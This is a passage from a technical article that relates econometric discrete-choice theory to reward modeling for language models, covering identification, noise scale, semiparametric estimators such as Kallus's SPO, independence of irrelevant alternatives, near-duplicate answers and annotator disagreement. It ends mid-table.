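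The argument holds when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is less convincing when a policy is trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the size of the gaps between scores then matters. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, equal starting probabilities and a penalty strength of 1, the best policy gave the first answer 67 percent of the time. Squaring the scores to 4, 1 and 0 keeps the same order but raises that share to 94 percent.

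The early successes also came from tasks where labelers mostly agreed, or where researchers had trained them to agree. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that deciding what makes a good summary is fairly straightforward, but that tasks where people might disagree about the right behavior would need more care. The missing tools are most likely to matter on those tasks.

Students of the subject now learn those tools early. In a Stanford lecture, Koyejo explains that "utility" in choice models corresponds to "reward" in reinforcement learning. The lecture's reading list includes Train's 1986 textbook, a paper by McFadden and Train, and the paper on DPO. In a class exercise, students design a choice model for judging a language model, deciding whom to ask and whether to pool the answers or model each person separately.

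## What pairwise choices reveal about a reward

Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. More comparisons reduce sampling error, but they cannot determine a quantity that comparisons do not identify. In the simplest case, all annotators share the same utility for every answer and differ only through noise, so there is no distribution of tastes to recover. Even then, unlimited comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined.

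### The level of each prompt's scores

Comparing two answers to the same prompt gives information only about the gap between their scores. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a coding question 2 and 1, and two answers to a cooking question 0.5 and −0.5. Adding 10 to both cooking scores leaves their gap at 1, so no prediction changes. Even unlimited comparisons within prompts therefore can't determine the constant that could be added to all of a prompt's scores, and each prompt has its own. This is why DPO's formula could reverse the order of two rewards from different states in Rawat's engine example.

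A trained network produces a definite level for each prompt, but that level comes from its architecture and training procedure, not from the annotators. Developers rely on these arbitrary levels when they send every answer scoring below zero to a human reviewer, or when they use average scores to find the topics a chatbot handles badly. Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt is safe, because the level is the same for all of them.

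Comparing answers to different prompts would leave only one constant undetermined for the whole data set. Sun and colleagues note that the theory doesn't require the two answers to share a prompt, and they found that reward models trained on randomly matched prompts were better at picking good answers. They attribute the gain to larger gaps in reward between the two answers, which make labeling mistakes rarer. In their calculation for normally distributed rewards, doubling the spread raises the share of correct labels from 67.5 to 77.8 percent. The benefit was greatest when answers to the same prompt were of similar quality, and it faded when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten answers.

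The annotators in these experiments were existing reward models, which can score any answer to any prompt. But a person may have no settled way to decide whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre bug fix.

### Scale and noise

The logit formula has so far used noise of a fixed size. If *s* is the scale of the Gumbel noise, the probability that the first answer wins is

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V₁ − V₂) / s))

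Only the ratio of the utility gap to the noise matters.

| Utilities of the two answers | Noise scale | Gap divided by noise | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 |

Doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish strong preferences with a lot of noise from weak preferences with little. Econometricians and reward modelers both set the noise scale *s* to 1. A score gap of 1 then means a utility gap equal to the actual noise scale, which remains unknown.

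In 1993 the choice researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned that this convention makes it misleading to compare coefficients from different data sets. Suppose a logit fitted to specialists' choices gives a weight of 2.0 to accuracy and 0.8 to brevity, while one fitted to crowd workers' choices gives 1.0 and 0.4. Both of the specialists' weights are twice as large, so the two groups trade accuracy against brevity at the same rate of 2.5 to 1. They could have identical tastes, with the specialists choosing half as noisily, yet comparing the accuracy weights alone would suggest that the specialists care twice as much about accuracy. If the crowd workers' weights were instead 1.0 and 0.8, a difference in noise could not explain the gap, and the two groups' tastes would have to differ.

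The remedy is to fit both data sets together with common weights and a free ratio between their noise levels, then check whether separate weights fit much better. The data identify this ratio but not the individual noise levels. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe a version called the heteroscedastic conditional logit, for groups that share the same preferences but differ in noise. Some researchers argue that much of the apparent variation in people's tastes is a scale effect, in which all of a person's weights are larger or smaller by the same factor. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* allows for variation in both tastes and scale. Davis and colleagues cite a warning that even a model with both may be unable to distinguish them.

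A reward model's average score gaps may be larger in one data set than in another only because the annotators were more careful. The size of the gaps still affects policy training. The earlier policy, trained on scores of 2, 1 and 0, wrote the first answer 67 percent of the time. If annotators with the same preferences had been twice as noisy, the scores would have been 1, 0.5 and 0, and the share would have fallen to 51 percent. Halving the penalty would bring the share back to 67 percent. But no single penalty can correct for noise that varies by topic. If annotators find medical answers harder to judge than jokes, the reward model compresses the gaps between medical answers, and training changes the policy too little on those prompts.

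### Coverage

Suppose annotators compare answer A with B, and C with D, but never compare across the pairs. The Bradley–Terry model can then estimate the difference in score within each pair, but not between the pairs, because adding the same constant to the scores of C and D doesn't change the fit. Comparing B with C lets the model estimate the missing difference. If A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 0.5 higher than C, then A scores 1.5 higher than C, even though nobody has compared A with C.

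Most answers in reward modeling appear in only one comparison, so features have to link the comparisons. If a score is a weighted sum of length and politeness, a varied set of pairs can determine both weights, which then apply to answers that nobody has compared. But if the two answers in every pair are equally polite, the weight on politeness drops out of every comparison. A neural network trained on these pairs will still score a rude answer, but the score will depend on how the network extrapolates.

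Sun and colleagues show that when comparisons cover the features, the estimated reward gap between two answers approaches the true gap over most of the feature space, under smoothness and training conditions that make the predicted probabilities converge. The guarantee weakens as the preference for one answer becomes stronger. If the true probability that one answer is preferred is 50 percent, an estimate one percentage point too low understates the reward gap by 0.04. If the true probability is 99 percent, the same error understates it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. This is in tension with their argument for comparisons across prompts, where wider gaps make the order easier to judge.

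### When the noise distribution is unknown

The choice probability predicted by adding reward gaps along a chain of comparisons also depends on the link function. If A beats B 73.1 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, then A should beat C 88.1 percent of the time under a logistic curve, 89.1 percent under a normal curve and 96.2 percent under a straight line. Judgments comparing A with C could quickly rule out the straight line, but distinguishing the logistic curve from the normal one would take several thousand judgments of that pair.

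Economists have developed estimators that do not require choosing a curve. In 1975 Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator, which picks the weights that correctly predict the most choices. It assumes only that people choose the better option more than half the time. The following year McFadden described it as robust to the choice of curve but said it did not use data efficiently. Manski developed the theory further in 1985.

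We can learn the relative size of two weights by predicting only which option most people choose, because the majority switches at the point where the two weighted differences cancel out. Suppose commuters split evenly between two routes when one is ten minutes faster and costs two dollars more, and most choose the slower route if the faster one's fare rises slightly. Ten minutes must then be worth two dollars. We cannot tell from the majority's choices how strongly commuters feel about time or money, so the weights are identified only up to a common multiplier.

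The argument depends on utility being a weighted sum. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, notes that with a flexible utility function, such as a neural network, many rewards are compatible with the same majority choices. For example, scoring three options 2, 1 and 0 produces the same winners as scoring them 10, 1 and 0. Maximum score also converges slowly. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators.

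Stephen Cosslett (1983) and Roger Klein and Richard Spady (1993) obtained stronger results by adding an assumption. They let the noise have any distribution but required it to be the same for every pair, so a single unknown curve links utility gaps to choice probabilities. Cosslett's estimator finds the weights and the rising curve that together make the observed choices most probable. For each candidate set of weights, Klein and Spady's estimator calculates the utility gaps, estimates the curve by averaging the outcomes of comparisons with similar gaps, and uses that curve in the likelihood. According to Kallus, their estimator reaches the best possible large-sample precision, a limit that Cosslett had derived.

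| Estimator | Assumption about the noise | What unlimited, varied comparisons determine |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Gumbel, the same for every pair | Utility gaps relative to the noise |
| Cosslett; Klein and Spady | Any distribution, the same for every pair | Weights up to a common multiplier, and the link function |
| Maximum score | Better option wins most often; noise may vary by pair | Weights up to a common multiplier if utility is a weighted sum; otherwise only which option is better |

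The estimators of Cosslett and of Klein and Spady require one common curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities. If annotators are noisier on medical questions than on jokes, these estimators are misspecified, while maximum score still works.

### Kallus's semiparametric preference optimization

Economists designed these methods to estimate a few weights. Kallus adapts them to train a language model, which has far too many parameters to identify. The goal is a policy with the highest average reward that doesn't drift from the reference model by more than a fixed amount. His method works with several measures of drift, including the usual one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's answers.

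For KL divergence, the best policy has the exponential form from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. Write *h* for the log of the best policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference probability, and β for the penalty strength that exactly uses up the budget. The gap between two rewards is then β(h₁ − h₂), because the prompt's constant cancels. If Φ is the unknown link function, the probability that the first answer wins is

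P(1 beats 2) = Φ( r₁ − r₂ ) = Φ( β(h₁ − h₂) ) = Ψ( h₁ − h₂ )

where Ψ is the curve Φ with its horizontal axis rescaled by β. Economists call this a single-index model, because the prompt and both answers affect the choice only through one number, h₁ − h₂. Each candidate policy implies its own value of that number for every comparison. If the set of policies that training can reach includes the best one, that policy and some curve Ψ fit the data correctly.

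Learning does not require a known β, since Ψ can have any steepness. In the earlier DPO example, the three answers had log ratios of 0.973, −0.027 and −1.027. Doubling all three and stretching the curve to twice its width would leave every choice probability unchanged. The drift budget then determines the scale. The best policy in that example had a KL divergence of 0.323 from the reference. With the doubled log ratios, a penalty strength of 2 gives the same policy and therefore the same divergence. This final adjustment requires only prompts, not more human judgments.

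An unknown curve creates a further ambiguity, because a different curve can compensate for uneven stretching of the gaps between rewards. Having three or more possible answers per prompt helps, because their gaps must add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, then A must lead C by 3. The stretched gaps 1, 3 and 4 have the same order and also add up, so another curve could fit them equally well. But if three other answers have gaps of 1, 1 and 2, the same stretching would give 1, 1 and 3, which do not add up, so that alternative is ruled out. Kallus proves that when the gaps are varied enough, only a common multiplier remains undetermined. Annotators do not have to rank three answers at once, as long as the data include comparisons among enough different answers.

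His guarantees also require coverage. Drawing both answers independently from the reference model meets this requirement, because a policy that can drift only a limited amount from the reference model cannot produce answers that the reference model never would. Comparisons collected from another model may miss some of the reference model's answers.

Kallus offers three ways to learn the policy. One, profiled SPO, follows Cosslett. It sorts the comparisons by the index that the current policy implies, fits the best rising step curve to their outcomes, adjusts the policy to fit that curve, and repeats. Kallus proves that exact optimization would converge on the right policy but gives no rate of convergence. The loss can also jump when the policy changes slightly.

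Like Klein and Spady, orthogonalized SPO estimates the curve by local averaging. Errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy, so a rough estimate does little harm. However, the estimated curve may slope downward, so a policy favoring the worst answers can fit as well as one favoring the best. Kallus resolves this by checking whether the index is positively correlated with annotators' choices.

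Ranking SPO, which builds on an estimator by Aaron Han (1987), avoids estimating a curve by looking at comparisons in pairs. A good policy should give a higher index to comparisons that the first answer won than to those it lost. Kallus's practical version changes DPO's loss only slightly. If *s* is the log ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, DPO with a penalty strength of 1 adds up log(1 + exp(−s)) over comparisons, while Ranking SPO adds up log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ + sⱼ))) over pairs of comparisons.

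The ranking method is simpler but has weaker guarantees. For one class of flexible policies, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as much data with the orthogonalized method and about 4,000 times as much with exact ranking. The ranking loss used in practice approximates exact ranking with a logistic curve, so the ranking theorem does not directly apply to it.

Kallus tested the methods on simulated annotators, whose link function he set by averaging two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. With no shift, the result is an ordinary logistic curve, and a reward gap of 0.5 gives the better answer an 88.1 percent chance of winning. With the largest shift, 1.5, the curve is almost flat in the middle, and the same gap gives only a 50.9 percent chance.

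In the first experiment, small neural networks trained on 1,000 comparisons chose among 10 actions, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times. At a KL budget of 0.2, all methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO's average reward fell as the link shifted further from logistic. The ranking method's reward changed little under small shifts but fell under larger ones. The profiled method's reward was lower overall but stayed roughly level, and the orthogonalized method did best at every shift.

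The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, a larger reward model scored them, and a shifted curve turned the score gaps into simulated choices. At a KL budget of 0.5, the methods performed similarly under a logistic link, but DPO again fell behind the other methods as the link moved further from logistic. Of the three alternatives to DPO, the ranking method was the most stable this time, and the other two were noisy.

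The language-model experiment provides little evidence. Kallus ran it four times, with 25 training updates per run and 64 evaluation prompts, and he advises reading the results qualitatively. Both experiments show that a wrong link function can harm DPO, but no human made any of the choices, so the results do not show how far human annotators depart from the logistic curve.

### When the order of rewards is enough

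Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, which would make much of this work unnecessary. They prove a theorem that connects a model's agreement with annotators to its agreement with the true order, but the conditions are demanding. If annotators are right at least 97.3 percent of the time on every pair, and a reward model agrees with 99.5 percent of their choices, the theorem guarantees only that the model orders at least 70 percent of pairs correctly.

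Their experiments make a stronger case. They replaced the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it was chosen or rejected in its pair. The answer's score is its predicted log-odds of being chosen. The classifier estimates how often an answer would be chosen across the pairs it might appear in, rather than its chance against a particular alternative. Developers can use any standard classification method, including decision trees, because the model no longer has to subtract one score from another.

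Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models, two data sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and simulated annotators who made mistakes on 5 to 38 percent of pairs. Each learned reward model picked the answer it rated highest out of 500, and the reward model that had simulated the annotators scored the pick. The classifiers generally did better across training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

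The classifiers' success is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula, up to scale, so a wrong link function cannot explain it. One possible explanation is that estimating accurate probabilities is harder than predicting winners, as Sun and colleagues suggest, and that this extra difficulty hurts performance when labels are noisy. Human labels are probably noisy enough for this to matter. OpenAI's summarization researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, which would imply an error rate of about 16 percent if each of them made independent mistakes at the same rate.

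But picking the best of 500 answers tests only the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues chose this test partly because training a separate policy for each run would have taken too much compute.

The size of the gaps between rewards matters whenever training compares imperfect policies, including under a drift penalty. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Policy A always gives the second answer, and policy B gives the first 40 percent of the time and the third 60 percent. Their average rewards are 1 and 0.8, so policy A is better. Squaring the rewards keeps the answers in the same order but changes the averages to 1 and 1.6, which makes policy B look better. A policy that always gave the first answer would have the highest average under either set of rewards, but a drift penalty or a limited model may rule it out.

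Kallus wants to recover the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, which requires more than their order but less than the exact gaps. With a fixed drift budget, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, but stretching some gaps more than others can change it. With a fixed penalty strength, the common multiplier also affects the best policy. He still sees value in methods that learn only the order. DPO can be understood as a smooth approximation to maximum score, and a policy trained this way is at least optimized for some reward that ranks answers in the same order as the true one.

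The intended use therefore affects which comparisons are worth collecting. A developer who will only pick the best of several answers can learn a lot from pairs that clearly differ in quality, because annotators rarely get them wrong. Policy training also needs close pairs, on which annotators often disagree, because the rate of disagreement shows how large the gaps in quality are.

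## What happens when options are similar

The logit model treats two answers with equal scores the same whether they are nearly identical or have nothing in common. This does little harm when annotators choose between two answers, but when they choose among three or more, the model can score a less popular answer above a more popular one.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Luce's independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, has an exact definition. Take two options *i* and *j*, and any two choice sets C and D that both contain them. IIA requires that

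P(i | C) / P(j | C) = P(i | D) / P(j | D)

Independent Gumbel noise leads to the conditional logit, in which the ratio of the probabilities of options i and j does not depend on what else is on offer. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves exp(rᵢ − rⱼ). A new option must therefore take share from all the existing options in proportion to their shares.

Hausman and McFadden (1981) point out in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* that the independence of irrelevant alternatives lets an analyst estimate the model from choices between two options and then forecast choices from a larger set. Similarly, a reward model trained on pairs of answers can predict which of ten answers people would pick, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on how well the assumption holds.

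### A pony and two bicycles

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that Luce's model gives similar options too large a combined share. In McFadden's illustration, half of people choose a pony and half choose a bicycle. If a second bicycle is added that differs only in color, people who wanted a pony still want one, and the rest divide between the bicycles. But the logit gives all three options the same score, because people split evenly between any two of them, so it predicts that each will get a third of the choices.

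| Option | Share against any one other option | Plausible share of the three-way choice | Logit prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Red bicycle | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Blue bicycle | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The mistake is assuming that the noises are independent. Part of the noise is whether a person prefers animals to machines, and somebody who dislikes machines will dislike both bicycles. If the noises were independent, the blue bicycle would have a separate chance of appealing to people who had rejected the red one. The same problem arises with two paraphrases of an answer, because an annotator who dislikes one will probably dislike the other.

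### Why another curve does not help

Kallus's methods replace the logistic curve, but that doesn't solve this problem. If three options have equal scores and independent noise terms drawn from the same distribution, each wins a third of the time by symmetry, whatever the distribution.

McFadden makes a more general argument about "simply scalable" models, which give each option one average utility and compute choice probabilities from those averages alone, regardless of which options resemble each other. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1972 that all such models share a property called order independence, which means that if people choose X more often than Y when both are available, any other option must be chosen more often against Y than against X.

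The pony example breaks this rule. In the three-way choice, people pick the pony more often than the red bicycle. The blue bicycle should therefore beat the red bicycle more often than it beats the pony, but it beats each of them half the time. No combination of average utilities and a curve can fit these choices.

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it is simply scalable too. The model McFadden called the "universal" logit avoids this restriction by letting an option's utility depend on the attributes of all the other options, but Hausman and McFadden found it hard to interpret in economic terms. The equivalent in reward modeling would be a network that reads all the candidate answers before scoring any of them. An answer's score would then depend on the other candidates, but policy training needs a score for an answer on its own.

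### Econometric remedies and their costs

Hausman and McFadden's test, published in 1984, checks whether IIA holds in a given data set. The analyst fits a logit to the full choice set, then drops an option and refits the model to the people who chose one of the others. If IIA holds, the two sets of weights should differ only by sampling error. Call the weights θ_C for the full set and θ_A for the reduced one. The test statistic is

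T = (θ_A − θ_C)′ [ cov(θ_A) − cov(θ_C) ]⁻¹ (θ_A − θ_C)

where cov measures the sampling error in each set of weights. A large T means that the weights moved further than chance would explain.

Hausman and McFadden tried the test on 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. When they dropped the households without a dryer, the weight on running costs almost tripled while the weight on purchase price stayed the same. The implied rate at which people discount future running costs fell from about 120 percent a year to about 40 percent. The test statistic, T, was 20.9, and if the logit were correct it would exceed 16.8 only 1 percent of the time. The test is easy to run because it uses ordinary logit software, but a rejection does not identify the cause. Hausman and McFadden stress that a poor choice of explanatory variables could also lead to one.

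If the logit fails, the analyst can sort similar options into groups, or nests, and fit a nested logit. In the pony example, the two bicycles form a nest and the pony stands alone. The probability of choosing the pony is

P(pony) = exp(V_pony) / ( exp(V_pony) + exp(λI) ), where I = log( exp(V_red/λ) + exp(V_blue/λ) )

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the options in the nest are more alike. If all three utilities are zero, the pony's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). At λ = 1 the model is an ordinary logit and the share is one third. The share rises to 41 percent at λ = 0.5 and 48 percent at λ = 0.1, and approaches one half as λ goes to zero.

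The main drawback of a nested logit is that someone has to choose the nests. Greene notes in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that IIA still applies within each nest, so a mistake in the grouping brings the problem back. Nested logit belongs to a larger family, the generalized extreme value models, which keep convenient formulas while allowing correlated noise. Ransom's *Lecture 5 GEV* includes a 1997 model from this family in which an option can belong to several nests. A transport planner can reasonably group trains with buses, but a reward model would need separate nests for every prompt, and it may be unclear how to group two answers that share a conclusion but differ in tone.

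The multinomial probit handles similar options without nests, by giving the options normally distributed noise and estimating how that noise is correlated across them. If the two bicycles' noise terms have a correlation of 0.9, the pony's is independent, and all three options have the same average utility and noise variance, the pony's share is 45 percent. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Hausman and Wise, 1978) applied the model to commuters choosing among three ways of getting to central Washington, D.C., and its predictions differed substantially from the logit's.

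The probit was hard to compute because it has no simple formula for choice probabilities, and each additional option adds a dimension to the integral. Wise and Hausman considered four or five options feasible, while McFadden had called the calculation demanding at that size and impractical beyond it. Charles Manski was already working on a substitute that simulates many draws of the noise and counts how often each option has the highest utility.

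### When annotators choose from several answers

Reward modelers run into the pony problem when they ask annotators to pick the best of several answers. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) demonstrate it in *RLHF and IIA* with two kinds of answer, A and B. Sixty percent of people want an A answer, 40 percent want a B answer, and nobody cares which answer of the preferred kind they get. If people see one of each, A wins 60 to 40. If they see two A answers and one B answer, A's supporters split evenly between the two A answers, so the shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent. A logit fitted to the three-way choices scores B higher than A by log(4/3), or 0.29, whereas a logit fitted to the pairs correctly scores A higher, by 0.41.

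They then simulated the whole training process with a starting model that wrote A answers 80 percent of the time. When annotators chose between two answers, the policy learned to write A answers. With larger choice sets, it learned to write B answers almost exclusively, and DPO failed in the same way.

Their proof explains the difference. Among choice sets that contain both kinds, the reward model favors B if A's share of the picks is smaller than its share of the options. In a mixed pair, A makes up half of the options, so the reward model favors A if a majority picks it. In mixed sets of four from this starting model, A makes up 66 percent of the options on average but gets 60 percent of the picks, so the reward model favors B. The failure is therefore more likely when the starting model already writes more of what people want.

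Xu and colleagues also trained a real reward model on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and was instructed to prefer concise answers 30 percent of the time and informative ones 70 percent of the time. There were two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set had one answer of each kind, while each query in the second had one concise answer and three informative ones. The simulated annotators picked an informative answer about 70 percent of the time in both sets.

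The reward model trained on pairs matched about 70 percent of choices on new pairs and almost always scored the informative answer higher. The model trained on sets of four matched fewer than half, which is worse than guessing, and tended to score the concise answer higher. In those sets, each informative answer had received only about 23 percent of the picks, against 30 percent for the concise one. The experiment used a single prompt and an uneven mix of answers, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does. OpenAI's 2019 experiments, in which labelers picked the best of four passages, were vulnerable to the same error.

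Xu and colleagues suggest converting such choices into pairs, though they warn that this may have its own flaws. The conversion would not work in their experiment if annotators recorded only their favorite answer. Suppose they picked the concise answer for 30 of 100 queries and an informative one for the other 70. Each concise pick would count as three wins over informative answers, but each informative pick would count as only one win over the concise answer. The concise answer would therefore win 90 of these comparisons and lose 70.

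Full rankings contain enough information to correct this. Suppose annotators always rank the three informative answers together, either above or below the concise one. Splitting each ranking into all its pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, gives the informative answers 210 wins and the concise answer 90, so the informative answers win the correct 70 percent of these comparisons. The exploded logit also puts the informative answers ahead, but it predicts that each would beat the concise one 80 percent of the time.

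### Similar answers and training on pairs

Xu and colleagues say that the flaw "is not pronounced" in the most common method, which fits a reward model to pairs and then trains a policy on its scores. One reason is that this method never uses the reward model to forecast how people's choices would split among many answers. In the pony example, the logit's scores are correct because people like the three options equally, and only its forecast for the three-way choice is wrong.

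The drift penalty also helps because it ties the best policy to the starting probabilities. If an answer has a hundred equivalent wordings, they share its starting probability, so having more wordings does not raise the answer's total probability.

Some other algorithms lack this protection and can fail even on pairs. Inclusive learning aims to train a policy that reflects the range of preferences in a population, and uses the log of the policy's probability for an answer as the reward. In the example with 60 percent support for A, each A wording should be 1.5 times as probable as each B wording. Suppose there are 10 ways of writing A. Ignoring the drift penalty, the policy writes A answers 60 percent of the time if there are also 10 ways of writing B, 13 percent if there are 100, and 1.5 percent if there are 1,000. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, because a long answer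 can be worded in many more ways. They prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration.

Near-duplicates can also distort an ordinary reward model trained on pairwise comparisons if annotators disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, using three groups of annotators, with a different Bradley–Terry model for each group. The first three columns of numbers give each answer's worth to each group.

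| Answer | Worth to 40% of annotators | Worth to another 30% | Worth to the other 30% | Average win rate | Average win rate after copying C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.535 |
| C | 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.470 | 0.478 |

In the win rates, comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win. A single set of scores fitted to all the comparisons ranks the answers by average win rate, so A comes first. Adding an exact copy of C puts B first, although nobody's preferences have changed. This is because the copy doubles the weight of comparisons with C, and B beats C 64 percent of the time while A beats it 45 percent of the time. If everyone shared the same Bradley–Terry utilities, adding the copy would not change the order.

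Developers can merge exact copies before training, but language models rarely repeat an answer word for word. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, models tend to produce many variants of a few answers, differing in phrasing, order or length, and the number of variants may reflect how developers sampled and filtered the answers as much as what people prefer.

Procaccia and colleagues therefore want a training method to be robust to approximate clones. Adding an answer sufficiently close to an existing one should barely change the other answers' scores, and the two similar answers should receive nearly equal scores. Standard training does not meet this requirement. Their alternative represents each answer as a point in a space of possible answers. An answer's weight is the fraction of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, and a comparison's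 weight is the product of its two answers' weights.

For example, suppose the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the last answer lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The last answer and its copy get 0.025 and 0.395, a total of 0.42, which is close to the original's 0.375. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if every annotator's reward changes smoothly across the space.

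Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted method on descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, and each data set had 1,000 comparisons. Adding "restaurants" as a fourth topic, a near-copy of food, changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under standard training, while the weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same. The researchers built the example to expose the problem and acknowledge that it does not show how common clones are in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, which reward modeling rarely has, so they suggest grouping similar answers first.

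Like nested logit, the weighted method depends on someone deciding what counts as similar. The survey of social choice makes this point about choosing the space and the distance. Two medical answers that differ only by a "not" may be close together in the space, but annotators would value them very differently. An unusual answer far from the others also gets a large weight, even if a language model would never write it.

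### Whether pairs can test IIA

Researchers cannot test IIA directly with a data set of pairs, because the property concerns how the presence of a third option affects the odds between two others. Hausman and McFadden's test does not work on pairs either, since dropping one option leaves no choice to model. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, a logit with only two outcomes "can never have an IIA violation". Any unobserved factor that the two options share cancels out when people compare them.

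Pairwise choices can still be used to test the Bradley–Terry model, which implies that the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, the first two odds are both about 1.8, so A should beat C at odds of about 3.1, but it loses more often than it wins. One set of scores does not fit these choices, though an incorrect link function could also cause the test to fail. Passing the test does not show that IIA holds. Choices among the pony and the bicycles pass perfectly, with odds of 1 for every pair, but violate IIA when all three are available. The missing information is the correlation between the noises. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that, for the probit, choices from sets of three can reveal this correlation.

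Adding options to a choice set directly tests whether the odds between the existing options stay the same. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports such a test on Jev, an AI model that returns a probability for each option it receives. The researchers added options to a base set, including exact copies and options similar to one already there. They also varied the order of the options and repeated runs to measure random variation. Every added option changed the odds between the correct option and its main rival by more than that variation. Developers could run a similar test on annotators by showing some of them two answers and others the same two plus a paraphrase of one.

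## What one reward model learns when people disagree

Developers usually pool the judgments of many annotators and fit one score per answer. This score estimates a shared utility if the annotators differ only through noise. If they have lasting differences in taste, they have no shared utility, and the score is a compromise between their preferences. The training loss determines which compromise, although developers rarely choose a loss with this in mind.

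### Neglected heterogeneity in econometrics

Econometricians first treated this as a problem of omitted variables. In linear regression, leaving out a variable that is unrelated to the others does not bias their estimated weights. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, recounts several failed attempts to find an equally comforting result for discrete choice. Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, showed what happens instead. Suppose the utility gap between two options is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus noise, and the analyst leaves out x₂. The term β₂x₂ then becomes part of the noise. Because a logit or probit fixes the size of the noise, the extra variation shrinks the remaining weight:

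fitted β₁ = β₁ / √( 1 + β₂² · var(x₂) / C² )

Here C² is the noise variance that the model assumes, which is 1 in a probit and 3.29 in a logit.

Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, tested the formula on simulated choices in which x₁, x₂ and the noise contributed equally to the variation in utility. The true weight on x₁ was 1, and the formula predicts an estimate of 0.71 when x₂ is omitted. The estimates averaged 0.66 because the combined noise no longer followed a logistic distribution. When x₂ took only two values, as it would if people belonged to two camps, the average fell to 0.61. In both cases, the average effect of x₁ on the probability of a choice was the same with and without x₂. Cramer also points out that omitting x₂ preserves the relative sizes of the remaining weights and the ranking of cases by predicted probability.

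Differences in taste are harder to dismiss, because they change the weights themselves. If people disagree about jokes, the disagreement adds a lot of variation to a comparison between a funny answer and a dry one, and none to a comparison between two dry answers. Suppose the noise is normal with variance 1, and the utility gap between two answers varies across people according to a normal distribution. With Φ standing for the normal curve,

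P(1 beats 2) = Φ( average gap / √( 1 + variance of the gap across people ) )

Suppose two pairs of answers each have an average gap of 1. If everyone agrees on the size of the gap in the first pair, the better answer wins 84 percent of the time. If the gap in the second pair has a variance of 8 across people, the better answer wins only 63 percent of the time. A model that ignores differences in taste estimates the second gap to be a third of the first.

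Econometricians can detect the problem with an extended logit from *Taste Variation in Discrete Choice Models* (Chesher and Santos Silva, 2002). It lets an analyst quickly gauge how much neglected taste variation affects the estimates, without specifying how tastes are distributed. Robust standard errors, a common precaution against a wrong model, are little help. *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors* (Guggisberg, 2018) explains that they correct the margin of error around an estimate, but in discrete choice a wrong model usually makes the estimate itself converge on the wrong value.

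### A mild majority and an intense minority

With two types of people, the fitted score can even have the wrong sign. Suppose annotators compare an answer with an alternative that is worth zero to everyone. The answer is worth 1 to 70 percent of them and −10 to the other 30 percent, so its average utility is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3

If each person chooses according to a logit model, people in the majority pick the answer 73.1 percent of the time and people in the minority almost never do, so 51.2 percent of all choices favor it. The reward model fits this share with a score of log(0.512/0.488), or about 0.05.

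| Minority's loss | Average utility | Share choosing the answer | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
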